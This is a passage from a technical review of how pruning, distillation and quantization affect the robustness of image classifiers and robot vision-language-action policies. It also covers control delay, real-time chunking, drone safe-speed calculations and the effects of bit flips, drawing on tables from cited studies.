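Shen and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and quantization on about 4,100 pictures of 31 kinds of office object. The pictures came from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The researchers trained each network on one source and tested it on the other two. A robot may face a similar change if its camera differs from the one that took its training pictures. The table gives averages for ResNet-50 and its smaller relatives.

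| Network | Weights | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 23.6 million | 92.6% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.2 million | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-50 | 11.2 million | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 11.2 million | 91.0% | 68.8% |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 3 points on the training source and 15 on new ones. The distilled network did much better than the pruned one of the same size, but on new sources it only matched a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher. Quantization did best. For the five ResNets trained on Amazon pictures, 8-bit quantization lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on Amazon pictures and 1.2 points on the others, so it did no extra harm on new sources. It also saved more memory, cutting the networks to about a quarter of their size, while the pruning here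 halved the number of weights.

The result may overstate the harm from pruning. Shen and colleagues say they retrained the pruned networks "from scratch", while the distilled ones started with weights trained on ImageNet. If the pruned networks started from random values, they had at most a few thousand office pictures to learn from, and much of their loss would come from the missing ImageNet training.

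Another of the study's results makes quantization look more protective than it is. A strong attack reduced the original ResNet-18's accuracy from 89% to zero, but the 8-bit version stayed at 88%. Such attacks calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Rounding turns that smooth response into flat steps, where tiny changes have no effect and the calculation can't show which way to change the pixels. Shen and colleagues point out that attackers can design around this. Under a heavy attack that adds random black and white pixels and doesn't need this calculation, two of the five quantized networks were more accurate than their originals and three were less accurate.

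Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of compression in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*. They adapted ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, to CIFAR-10 and compressed each in 15 ways. Of the 45 compressed networks, 31 did at least as well as their originals on corrupted pictures. The table gives averages over the three networks, with errors on corrupted pictures shown as a percentage of the original network's.

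| Version | Clean accuracy | Errors on corrupted pictures | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 100 | 1 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, no further training | 84.2% | 105.5 | 4.1 |
| Half the weights pruned, with further training | 88.2% | 88.0 | 1.6 |
| Pruned, trained with simulated rounding, then 8 bits | 88.2% | 88.8 | 5.6 |
| Trained with simulated rounding, then 8 bits | 73.5% | 141.8 | 4.2 |

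The versions that improved had all received further training, and their accuracy on clean pictures rose too. The pruned networks made about a fifth fewer errors on clean pictures and 12% fewer on corrupted ones. The gain may therefore come from the extra training, which could have helped the original network as well. Plain 8-bit rounding, the study's most direct test of compression, raised errors by about 6% on corrupted pictures and 7% on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, most of the improvement from pruning disappeared, and the score for errors on corrupted pictures was 98.

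The last row shows that a standard method can also fail badly. In the worst case, a ResNet-50 made twice as many errors on corrupted pictures as the original. But its accuracy on clean pictures had also fallen, from 88% to 63%, so an ordinary test would have exposed the problem.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a newer study of a related task, also finds little harm at 8 bits. It covers 26 networks that estimate how many people are in a picture. On one of its datasets, Gaussian noise raised the counting error by 49% at 32 bits and 51% at 8 bits, relative to each version's error on clean pictures. Motion blur raised it by 17% and 20%, and snow by 54% and 49%.

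Rounding can even help against noise. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantization methods to ten CLIP-type networks, which classify a picture by matching it to short descriptions. In more than 700,000 test runs, robustness to noise improved, mostly in successful cases of 8-bit quantization, but robustness to changes such as drawings instead of photographs did not. They attribute this to rounding errors drowning out the faintest patterns inside the network, which then has to rely on coarse features, such as overall shape, that noise disturbs less. The faint patterns also carry fine distinctions, so losing them can hurt when the pictures themselves change.

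### Four bits and fewer

The results get worse at 4 bits. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded the weights of several classifiers to 4 bits without retraining. One was DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, which divides a picture into squares and relates them to one another. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on clean ImageNet pictures, but from 39.5% to 33.8% on pictures with greatly reduced contrast.

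The next table shows its average accuracy across reduced contrast and three kinds of noise, all at the highest strength in ImageNet-C. The last column gives the accuracy after a repair that Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues developed.

| Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% | – |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
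| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

At 3 bits the network still gets almost three quarters of the clean pictures right, but it has lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy on corrupted ones. At 2 bits it is useless on both. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose the four corruptions from among the worst cases to show the problem, so the average loss at 4 bits is probably smaller. The loss also depends on the kind of shift. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeiT-S lost 4 points on sketches and about 1 point on paintings.

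A ResNet-50 in the same study lost only 0.15 points under impulse noise. However, its file shrank from 97.8 to just 91.0 MB, so the software must have left most of its weights at full precision. This makes the result weak evidence of how well such networks tolerate 4-bit quantization.

The 4-bit DeiT-S kept its activations at higher precision. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well does far more damage, even on clean pictures. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports that four transformers of the same design held up fairly well at 8 and 6 bits, but lost between 12% and 17% in accuracy when both weights and activations had 4 bits. "Four-bit" on a product sheet can mean that only the weights have 4 bits or that the activations do too, and this difference also matters for quantized robot policies.

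### Why the starting network and the dataset matter

The four transformers differed only in their training. The most accurate one, trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures, lost the most accuracy when quantized to 4 bits, and one trained more simply lost the least. High accuracy before compression is therefore a poor guide to accuracy afterwards.

Bouguerra and colleagues found a better way to predict how much accuracy a network loses to simple rounding, which is to delete weights at random and measure the drop in accuracy. The networks that lost the most accuracy from deletion also tended to lose the most from rounding, with a correlation of 0.91. Both tests seem to measure redundancy, meaning how much of a network's work other weights can take over. Networks trained on carefully filtered pictures had more redundancy than those trained on messy collections from the web, and one small,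 well-trained network lost less accuracy from rounding than some larger ones. An engineer could run the deletion test before deciding how far to compress a model.

A harder task also leaves a network with less redundancy. In the study by Hooker and colleagues, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected two of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, compared with 637 of 1,000 in ImageNet. This may be one reason the most encouraging pruning results come from CIFAR-10. Reading handwritten digits is easier still, and *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that pruning a three-layer network for this task did not significantly increase its sensitivity to hardware faults. A drone that has to recognise many kinds of object in all weathers has a task closer to ImageNet.

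### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to include corrupted pictures when retraining the network. Liebenwein and colleagues picked nine corruptions and applied one of them, or none, at random to each training picture. After this training, ResNet-20 could lose about 85% of its weights when tested on those nine corruptions, as many as on clean pictures after ordinary training. It could lose far fewer under some corruptions outside the nine, even though these belonged to the same broad groups of noise, blur, weather and digital defects. The method also requires a full round of training after each round of pruning, and developers must guess the corruptions in advance.

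Retraining on corrupted pictures can also reduce accuracy on clean ones. *Boost Embodied AI Models with Robust Compression Boundary* (2025) proposes a way to limit this loss. An engineer first fine-tunes the original network slightly on pictures with rain, snow or darkness and records which weights change most. The software then uses corrupted pictures to guide the compression of those weights and compresses the rest in the usual way. This method still requires a collection of corrupted pictures and several more steps before the model is ready for the device.

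Another approach, which needs no corrupted pictures, adds a penalty during training that grows with the network's sensitivity to small changes in the input. This favors weights that make the output change slowly. Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing*, tested this on tiny quantized networks for physics experiments, one with only 2,288 weights. An approximation keeps the extra computation negligible. The penalty did not always help, so engineers would have to test it on their own network.

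If a quantized network is already in use, retraining it may be too expensive. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues leave its weights alone and correct its last step. A classifier ends with a list of features u, which it multiplies by a table of weights W to get a score for each category. Recti-Q adds a correction from two small tables, A and B:

scores = Wu + (α/r)·BAu.

A condenses the features to r numbers, B turns these into a correction for each category, and α sets the correction's strength. B starts at zero, so at the start of training the answers are the same as the quantized network's. Training for ImageNet took five passes through 5% of the original training pictures, all clean. The correction added 0.34 MB to a 26 MB network. A smaller correction for the collection of paintings and sketches took up 6 KB, little enough to send to a robot over a poor satellite link.

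The repair takes little computation but restores only part of the lost accuracy. It recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to 4-bit rounding under reduced contrast, but less than a tenth of the loss under noise. With the ResNet-50, it raised accuracy under impulse noise by 7.4 points, although rounding had lowered it by only 0.15. Most of that gain therefore cannot come from repairing rounding damage, and a similar correction might have improved the original network too. The correction also depends on the features it receives, so it can do almost nothing at 2 bits.

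An even simpler correction improves the network's confidence without changing which category scores highest. Bouguerra and colleagues multiplied all of a quantized network's scores by one number, which they chose using 1,000 labeled pictures. This reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original networks. A device that asks for help or slows down when its model's confidence is low could benefit, provided that the confidence stays accurate in bad weather.

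A network can also adapt while it is working. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a quantized classifier after every 64 pictures, about two seconds of video at 30 pictures per second. The longest test runs through 150 successive periods of corruption. The study measures computation by the number of times the network runs, because each run beyond the one that produces the answer takes computing time and battery power that a drone also needs for the next picture.

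## Robot arm policies moved from a server to the robot

Compression and delay may matter more for a robot arm than for an image classifier, because the arm works in a closed loop. Many robot arms now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction such as "pick up the tomato sauce" into a short sequence of movements. These models often run on a server beside the robot or in a distant data centre. Engineers who move one onto the robot may have to compress it, and the robot's smaller chip usually takes longer to compute each sequence.

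### From pictures and words to movements

A typical example is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, with about 2.7 billion weights. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on a robot with three cameras. An image network of 400 million weights turns each picture into 256 tokens, each a list of numbers describing one patch of the picture. A language model of 2 billion weights then processes these tokens and the instruction, about 800 tokens in all, in a single pass. A third network, the action expert, has 300 million weights and produces a chunk of 50 commands for the joints. At the usual rate of 50 commands per second, a chunk covers one second, and the robot often switches to a newer chunk before it has finished the old one.

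The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in n steps, ten by default:

new draft = old draft + v/n.

Here v is the direction of change that the action expert computes from the old draft and the observation. The action expert runs ten times per chunk, and the computer has to read its weights each time. At 16 bits per weight, those ten reads total 6 GB, compared with 4.8 GB for the other two networks together. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues estimate that on the Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, the action expert takes half the total time, although it has only a ninth of the weights.

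### The same tasks with and without quantization

A policy is a program that chooses a robot's movements. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) reports the most thorough test of quantized policies so far, with more than 180,000 simulated attempts at tasks. In each comparison, the original and quantized policies had the same trained weights, software and tasks, so only the quantization differed.

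The tests covered four policies and five quantization methods. The policies were π0.5 (the successor to π0), NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, and UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which both use language models of about 7 billion weights. The simplest quantization method is plain rounding. AWQ and GPTQ are general methods that use sample data to limit the damage from rounding. ActQuant and QuantVLA were designed for robots. ActQuant gives more bits to the weights that affect movements most, and QuantVLA combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations and then corrects some of the resulting errors.

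In the standard test, LIBERO, a simulated arm moves household objects in 40 tasks. The original policies solve 93% to 98% of them, which leaves little room to see differences. Bukhari and colleagues therefore added LIBERO-plus, a harder version that Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LIBERO-Plus*. It changes the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, or the amount of noise and blur in the pictures. The table shows the original policies' success rates and the change, in percentage points, after 4-bit quantization.

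| Policy | Original, standard tasks | Original, perturbed tasks | 4-bit method | Change, standard | Change, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 86.6% | Plain rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 on ActQuant's software | 97.0% | 82.9% | ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 78.2% | Plain rounding | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 78.2% | QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | 92.7% | 52.5% | GPTQ | +1.5 | −1.5 |
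| UniVLA | 92.7% | 52.5% | AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 73.0% | ActQuant | −1.3 | −4.9 |

Several versions showed no significant loss on the standard tasks but lost 1.5 to 4.3 points on the perturbed ones. As with the classifiers, testing under ordinary conditions missed part of the harm. But plain rounding to 4 bits did no measurable harm to three of the four policies, and 8-bit weights were safe for all four. The two methods designed for robots did worse than plain rounding. Both also round activations, which may partly explain this, although Bukhari and colleagues could not separate that effect from other differences.

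UniVLA was the only policy whose performance dropped significantly with the general 4-bit methods. It picks its movements from a fixed vocabulary, while the other three policies compute continuous values. A small rounding error can therefore make UniVLA choose a different movement, but would barely change the movement of another policy. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it.

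Results were worse at three bits. On the perturbed tasks, π0.5 lost 5.3 points with ActQuant and 4.8 with plain rounding, and OpenVLA-OFT lost 8.4 with ActQuant.

### How much of the fall comes from the original policy

Most of the drop under perturbation occurs even without quantization. The original GR00T scores almost 15 points lower on the perturbed tasks than on the standard ones, and quantizing it with QuantVLA adds about 4 points to that drop. UniVLA drops by 40 points without quantization.

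Fei and colleagues found that these policies are weakest when the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting pose changes. OpenVLA-OFT solved 97.1% of the original tasks and 92.4% with a new background, but only 76.7% with sensor noise, 59.7% with a different camera viewpoint and 37.2% with a different starting pose. For π0, the camera change cut success from 94.2% to 15.8%, and the new starting pose cut it to 6.6%. Many policies seem to have memorised where objects usually stand. They worked fairly well with extra objects on the table but often failed when the target had moved. When the instruction was left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of ten tasks, so it had hardly been using the words.

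A second camera helps a robot arm policy withstand disturbances. OpenVLA-OFT normally has one camera beside the arm and another on its wrist. A version without the wrist camera solved 51.4% of the tasks under sensor noise instead of 76.7%, and 16.8% instead of 59.7% when the outer camera moved. The second camera improved results more than any choice of quantization method in *LoopQ*, but it also gives the onboard computer more images to process.

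Real workplaces can change in several ways at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 policies on combinations of perturbations, and the average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one kind of perturbation to 2.9 with three. Training π0.5 further on examples of its weak spots raised its score under one combination by 31.8 points on scenes it had not seen. A robot maker with limited time would probably gain more from such training than from storing the weights at higher precision.

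Quantization still matters most when the task is difficult. LIBERO-plus grades its perturbations from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe), and the gap between GR00T and its QuantVLA version grows as the perturbations become more severe.

| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GR00T N1.5 | 87.0% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 75.2% | 56.2% |
| QuantVLA, 4-bit weights | 88.8% | 87.1% | 79.0% | 70.2% | 43.8% |

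The cause is probably the same as for the stop sign in fog. Under a severe perturbation, the policy is often close to choosing the wrong action, and a small rounding error can be enough to make it do so.

To save effort, engineers sometimes check a quantized policy by comparing its movements with the original's on recorded pictures. Bukhari and colleagues found that this comparison poorly predicts how many tasks the policy solves. Among π0.5 versions quantized with plain rounding, AWQ or GPTQ, the average difference in movements varied about twentyfold, yet the versions solved equally many tasks. The check also failed to predict a crash. On a single picture, a value inside one AWQ version grew too large for its 16-bit format, so the software stopped and 68 attempts failed. A robot could work normally for weeks before encountering such a picture.

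### Small errors in long tasks

Some LIBERO tasks take up to 520 control steps. On the group with the longest tasks, 3-bit ActQuant cut π0.5's success from 93.8% to 87.0%, but it did not reduce success on a group of simpler, single-object tasks. If the chance of failure were the same at each of 520 steps, it would have risen from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 3,700 per step. A test of a few hundred separate steps would not detect such a change.

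In a closed loop, errors carry over from one step to the next, and how fast they add up depends on their direction. If each step turns the gripper 0.1 degrees too far to the left or right at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical total after 100 steps is about 1 degree, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every error goes the same way, the total is 10 degrees.

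In *DyQ-VLA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found two patterns of error in robot policies. The gripper's position errors scattered around a fairly stable average, and quantization widened the scatter. Its rotation errors were smaller at first but drifted in one direction as the task went on, even in the original policy. Quantization changed the rotation errors only slightly at each step, but a slight bias can add up. The team keeps a running estimate of the accumulated rotation error and subtracts part of it from the next commands. They also switch the activations to more bits when the policy reacts strongly to its own position errors. With these measures, the arm needed 18% to 20% fewer steps on average, and success rates stayed the same or rose.

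Shorter tasks can be more sensitive than long ones. QuantVLA's losses on GR00T came from two groups of shorter tasks, and the longest tasks were unaffected. One of the two groups fell by 12.3 points, a drop that an average over all tasks can hide.

### Less memory but no more speed

Quantization reduced memory use in every real low-bit version that Bukhari and colleagues measured. On the Thor, π0.5 needed 7.2 GiB at 16 bits and 3.3 to 3.5 GiB at 4 bits. On the H100, a data-centre chip, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 15.6 GiB to between 5.4 and 6.5 GiB. The Thor has room for these policies with or without compression, but a board with 8 GB may be able to run them only when they are compressed.

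The speed was disappointing. The table shows how long π0.5 takes for one chunk. "Compiled" means the software translated the whole network into efficient instructions in advance.

| Version of π0.5 | H100 | Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, compiled | 32 ms | 126 ms |
| 16 bits, *LoopQ*'s own software | 67 ms | 186 ms |
| 4 bits, weights converted back to 16 bits for use | 83 ms | 213 ms |
| 4 bits, calculation in 8-bit numbers | 89 ms | 247 ms |

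With the same software, the 4-bit versions are slower than the 16-bit version on both chips. They also use more energy, which matters for a battery-powered robot. The Thor module needed 14.7 joules per chunk at 16 bits and about 17 at 4 bits.

A simple formula explains most of this. The time for each operation in a network is at least

max(calculations / calculating speed, bytes / memory bandwidth).

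A 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes and is used in two calculations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The number of calculations per byte is therefore roughly the number of tokens the network processes together. An H100 chip can do about 214 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The language model in π0.5 processes 968 tokens in one pass, so calculating takes longer than reading the weights, and smaller weights save no time. The action expert processes only 10 commands at a time, so reading the weights takes longer than calculating, and smaller weights could save time. But all the methods tested on π0.5 leave the action expert at 16 bits.

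On the H100, the layers that these methods quantize took 11 of 131 milliseconds in the ordinary, uncompiled software. Even if they took no time, each chunk would arrive only 1.09 times as fast. Quantization also adds work, because each time the software runs the network, it has to convert the 4-bit weights back to a format the chip can calculate with.

This explanation is less complete for the Thor. Its memory is so much slower than an H100's that reading weights should limit the speed of even the language model, as Jiang, Clemons and colleagues calculated. Storing the weights in fewer bytes should therefore have made it faster, but the extra conversion work and software poorly suited to the chip probably outweighed the saving. Calculating in 8-bit numbers made the 4-bit versions 4% to 14% faster on the L4, another data-centre chip, but was the slowest option on the Thor. Bukhari and colleagues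 did not time the individual quantized layers on the Thor, so the exact cause is uncertain.

Better software may change the result. Zheng and colleagues report that their quantized policies ran 1.88 to 1.93 times as fast, with code they wrote for mixed precision. The code also merges several operations into one, so part of the speedup may not come from using fewer bits. In *LoopQ*, compiling the 16-bit policy made it almost twice as fast on the Thor, a larger speedup than any quantization method gave.

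Moving the policy to another chip had little effect on its decisions. With the same files and tasks, the H100, the L4 and the Thor produced the same result, success or failure, in 90% to 99% of attempts. However, the LIBERO simulation pauses while the policy computes, whereas a real tin of soup on a conveyor belt would keep moving.

### Delay counted in missed steps

At 50 commands per second, a control step lasts 20 milliseconds. If a policy needs δ milliseconds to answer, the number of whole steps that pass in the meantime is

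d = ⌊δ/20⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a comparison from May 2026, Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, converted Jiang, Clemons and colleagues' delay estimates for π0 into steps. The server chip in the table is NVIDIA's B100, and all the figures are estimates.

| Where π0 runs | Delay | Missed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Server chip on site, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
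| Server chip over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Server chip over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Server chip over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Distant cloud over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

Almost all of the 4G figure is network delay. The link adds 25 milliseconds in each direction, sending the pictures takes about 20, and the server's computation takes 3. A distant data centre adds another 100 milliseconds each way. An arm moving at 30 centimetres per second travels 1.6 centimetres while waiting for the onboard chip and 8 centimetres while waiting for the distant data centre.

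These estimates assume perfect software. On a desktop graphics card, a carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. The gap between predicted and measured speed was wider in *LoopQ*, where the slightly larger π0.5 took at least 126 milliseconds on the Thor, or 6 steps. The 4-bit versions made with plain rounding, AWQ or GPTQ took 213 to 260 milliseconds, or 10 to 13 steps, which is close to the estimate for π0 in a distant cloud.

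Measured times also make it less clear whether to run a policy on the robot or on a server. If π0.5 takes 32 milliseconds on an H100 and the 4G link adds about 70, the total is about 102 milliseconds, or 5 steps, compared with 6 steps on the robot's Thor. This total combines a measurement for π0.5 with a network estimate for π0, so it shows only that the two options are close.

Agouzoul tested how late answers affect SmolVLA, a small policy with about 600 million weights, by giving it pictures up to 20 steps old on simulated LIBERO tasks. Without any correction, success fell from about 61% with no delay to roughly 10–12% at 20 steps, based on 400 attempts at each delay.

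*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller drop on the same benchmark. Without correction, SmolVLA still solved 56.2% of the tasks at a delay of 20 steps, and π0.5 solved 68.3%. The difference probably comes from how the robot used each chunk. In *FutureRTC*, the robot discarded commands whose time had already passed and requested a new chunk after 25 commands, while Agouzoul's arm carried out all 50, including the outdated ones. How a robot handles late commands can matter more than the delay itself. When *FutureRTC* also tested SmolVLA starting each late chunk from its first command, success fell to 26.1% at a delay of 5 steps and 0.7% at 20.

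### How real-time chunking works

The simplest way to deal with delay is to stop the arm until the next chunk arrives. This makes the arm slow and jerky, and it can't react while it stands still. Another way is to compute the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. The old chunk might take the hand over a box while the new one, computed from a picture that is now out of date, goes around the side. Switching abruptly between them jolts the arm, and averaging them could steer it into the box.

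*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced real-time chunking to solve this. Suppose a chunk has 16 commands and the next chunk will take 4 steps to compute. During those steps the arm will carry out 4 more commands from the old chunk, so the algorithm treats them as the fixed start of the new one. The policy then fills in the rest to continue smoothly from them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

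The new chunk should also stay close to the later part of the old plan, but not so close that the robot ignores new information. Each old command i therefore gets a weight W between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 for the fixed commands and 0 for those beyond the end of the old chunk. In between it is

W = c·(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1).

Here H is the length of the chunk, d is the delay in steps, and s is the number of commands that the arm carries out before it switches. With H = 16, d = 4 and s = 5, the weight is 0.71 for command 4, 0.19 for command 7 and 0.01 for command 10, counting from 0. At each refinement step, the algorithm adds a correction to v that pulls the draft towards the old commands in proportion to these weights. The method needs no retraining, but calculating the corrections raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

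Black and colleagues tested it on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including plugging in network cables, folding laundry and lighting a candle with a match. The policy ran on a server connected to the robot over a local network, with a delay of about 6 steps. Adding 100 milliseconds raised the delay to about 11 steps, and adding 200 milliseconds raised it to about 16. The 480 attempts took 28 hours of robot time.

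With real-time chunking, the robot worked as fast with 200 milliseconds of added delay as with none. When it paused between chunks, it slowed steadily as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so violently at both added delays tested that the robot's safety stop triggered. Real-time chunking also helped when Black and colleagues excluded the pauses, so it must have prevented some mistakes as well as saved time. Its advantage was especially clear in lighting a candle, the only task the robot could not retry.

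Simulated tests are less favourable to real-time chunking. In the *FutureRTC* experiments, it did only slightly better than an abrupt switch until the delay was long. The table shows π0.5's success on the LIBERO tasks.

| Method | 5 steps late | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
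| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

Jiang, Zou and colleagues developed the method in the last row, so they had an interest in showing the weaknesses of its rival. Both sets of results can still be right. Black and colleagues measured the share of a task that the robot completed per unit of time. In five of the six tasks, the robot could retry until time ran out, so a missed grasp delayed it by a few seconds instead of ending the task. They also ran only 60 attempts for each method and delay, too few to rule out a moderate loss.

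Real-time chunking makes the movement smooth, but the policy still works from an old picture. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects part of this by calculating where the arm will be when the new chunk starts. The commands for the time in between are already set, so the robot can add those movements to its present position. FutureRTC also predicts what the cameras will show by then. In a version of SmolVLA that did not discard late commands, correcting only the arm's position raised success at 20 steps from 0.7% to 5.8%, and adding the predicted picture raised it to 67.5%. The two predictions together take about 3 milliseconds. They work best when the arm causes most of the change in the picture, because the robot's commands can't be used to predict that a person is about to move a cup.

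Another approach, called A2C2, adds a small network that uses the latest picture to adjust each command just before the arm carries it out. In Agouzoul's tests, A2C2 kept SmolVLA's success rate in the mid to high 60s, in percent, with delays of 4 to 15 steps, and at about 58% with a delay of 20 steps. The small network has 32 million weights and took 7 milliseconds to run on a desktop graphics card. It could probably run on the robot and correct commands from a large policy on a server.

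### When a server is better

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues conclude that a server usually answers faster than the robot's own computer. They estimate that even a desktop graphics card over Wi-Fi answers faster than the onboard Thor, as does a data-centre chip over 5G or a fast connection to the cloud. The Thor is faster when the robot has only 4G or the data centre is far away. Dividing one policy between the two computers rarely helps. If the server runs the language model and the robot runs the action expert, the server has to send the robot its intermediate results for every chunk, which takes an estimated 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G.

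A server can also run a larger policy. A hypothetical version of π0 with 16.7 billion weights would produce an estimated 39.7 chunks per second on a B100 and 2.1 on the Thor. The *FutureRTC* results suggest that size can make up for a good deal of delay. With an abrupt switch between chunks, π0.5 solved 76.3% of the tasks at 15 steps of delay, while the much smaller SmolVLA solved 70.3% at 5 steps. At 20 steps, π0.5 solved 68.3%, slightly less than SmolVLA at 5. The two policies also differ in design and training, so size may not be the only reason.

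All these figures assume a steady delay. On a real network the delay varies, and a policy prepared for 3 missed steps may miss 13. Real-time chunking allows for some variation by planning for the longest of its recent delays, but it can't replace a chunk that never arrives. If the link fails, the arm has at most one second of commands left. An arm on a workbench can stop and hold its position until the link returns, but a robot that is balancing or catching something can't safely stop.

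## A small drone with a slow processor and bit errors

Unlike a robot arm, which can usually wait for a late answer, a drone keeps flying while its computer works, so it has to fly slowly enough to stop for an obstacle the computer hasn't detected yet. A slow chip therefore makes the flight longer, which uses more of the battery. A small drone also has little weight or power to spare for protection against bit errors.

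### The fastest safe speed

Imagine a drone flying at speed v towards a wall that its camera can detect from d metres away. The computer needs t seconds to process the picture and choose an action, and in that time the drone travels another vt metres. Then it slows down at a rate a, which takes v²/(2a) metres. At the fastest safe speed, these two distances add up to exactly the camera's range:

vt + v²/(2a) = d.

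Solving for v gives

v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t).

For a drone that brakes at 6 m/s² and detects obstacles 5 metres away, the results are:

| Delay | 0 s | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest safe speed | 7.7 m/s | 7.5 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 5.3 m/s | 3.8 m/s |

A computer that cuts the delay from 0.5 to 0.05 seconds lets this drone fly 40% faster. Removing the last 0.05 seconds would add only 4%, because by then braking and the camera's range limit its speed.

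*Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022) uses the formula to work out whether a drone's computer, sensor or body limits its speed. In real flights of four drones with the same frame but different computers and loads, the predictions were off by 5.1% to 9.5%. The paper sets t to the time of the slowest stage, since the camera, computer and flight controller can work on successive pictures at the same time. This is somewhat optimistic because each picture still has to pass through all three stages, so the real delay can be as long as the sum of all three stage times.

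A faster chip can also make a drone slower. If it cuts the delay from 0.2 to 0.05 seconds, but its weight and cooling reduce the braking rate from 6 to 4 m/s², the safe speed falls from 6.6 to 6.1 m/s. Choosing a chip only for its low power can have the same effect. In one case that Krishnan and colleagues calculated, such a chip made decisions so slowly that a tiny drone's safe speed fell by a factor of 4.3.

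### The same flight on a desktop chip and an onboard chip

In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) ran the same navigation software on two real processors that steered a simulated drone. One, a 14-core Intel desktop chip, draws 165 watts. The other, a four-core ARM chip on a small NVIDIA board called the TX2, draws less than 15 watts.

| | Desktop chip | Onboard chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the chip | 165 W | under 15 W |
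| Flight time | 115 s | 322 s |
| Flight energy | 61.7 kJ | 177.1 kJ |

The drone with the onboard chip took 2.8 times as long because it responded more slowly to its surroundings. It also used almost three times as much energy, although its chip needed far less power. Over 115 seconds, a chip that draws 150 watts less saves about 17 kJ, but the longer flight used an extra 115 kJ. A real drone would have to lift the desktop chip's cooling and power supply, however, which would offset some of that chip's advantage.

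Both chips ran the same software, so the comparison isolates the effect of the hardware. The software built a map from a depth camera, searched for a path and steered along it, without using a neural network. A neural network that took as long to run would slow the drone in the same way, but the result can't show whether a network makes worse decisions on a small chip.

### What a flipped bit does to a number

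A slow chip still gives correct answers, whereas a bit error can make an answer slightly or wildly wrong.

An 8-bit format with a step of 0.01 stores a weight of 0.40 as the whole number 40, or 00101000 in binary. The first bit counts as −128, the next as 64, and so on down to 1. The common 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. It stores 0.40 as 1.6 × 2⁻² and adds 127 to the exponent, so the exponent bits hold 125, or 01111101.

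| Flipped bit | 8-bit integer | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lowest | 0.41 | 0.39999998 |
| Highest after the sign | 1.04 | about 1.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Sign | −0.88 | −0.40 |

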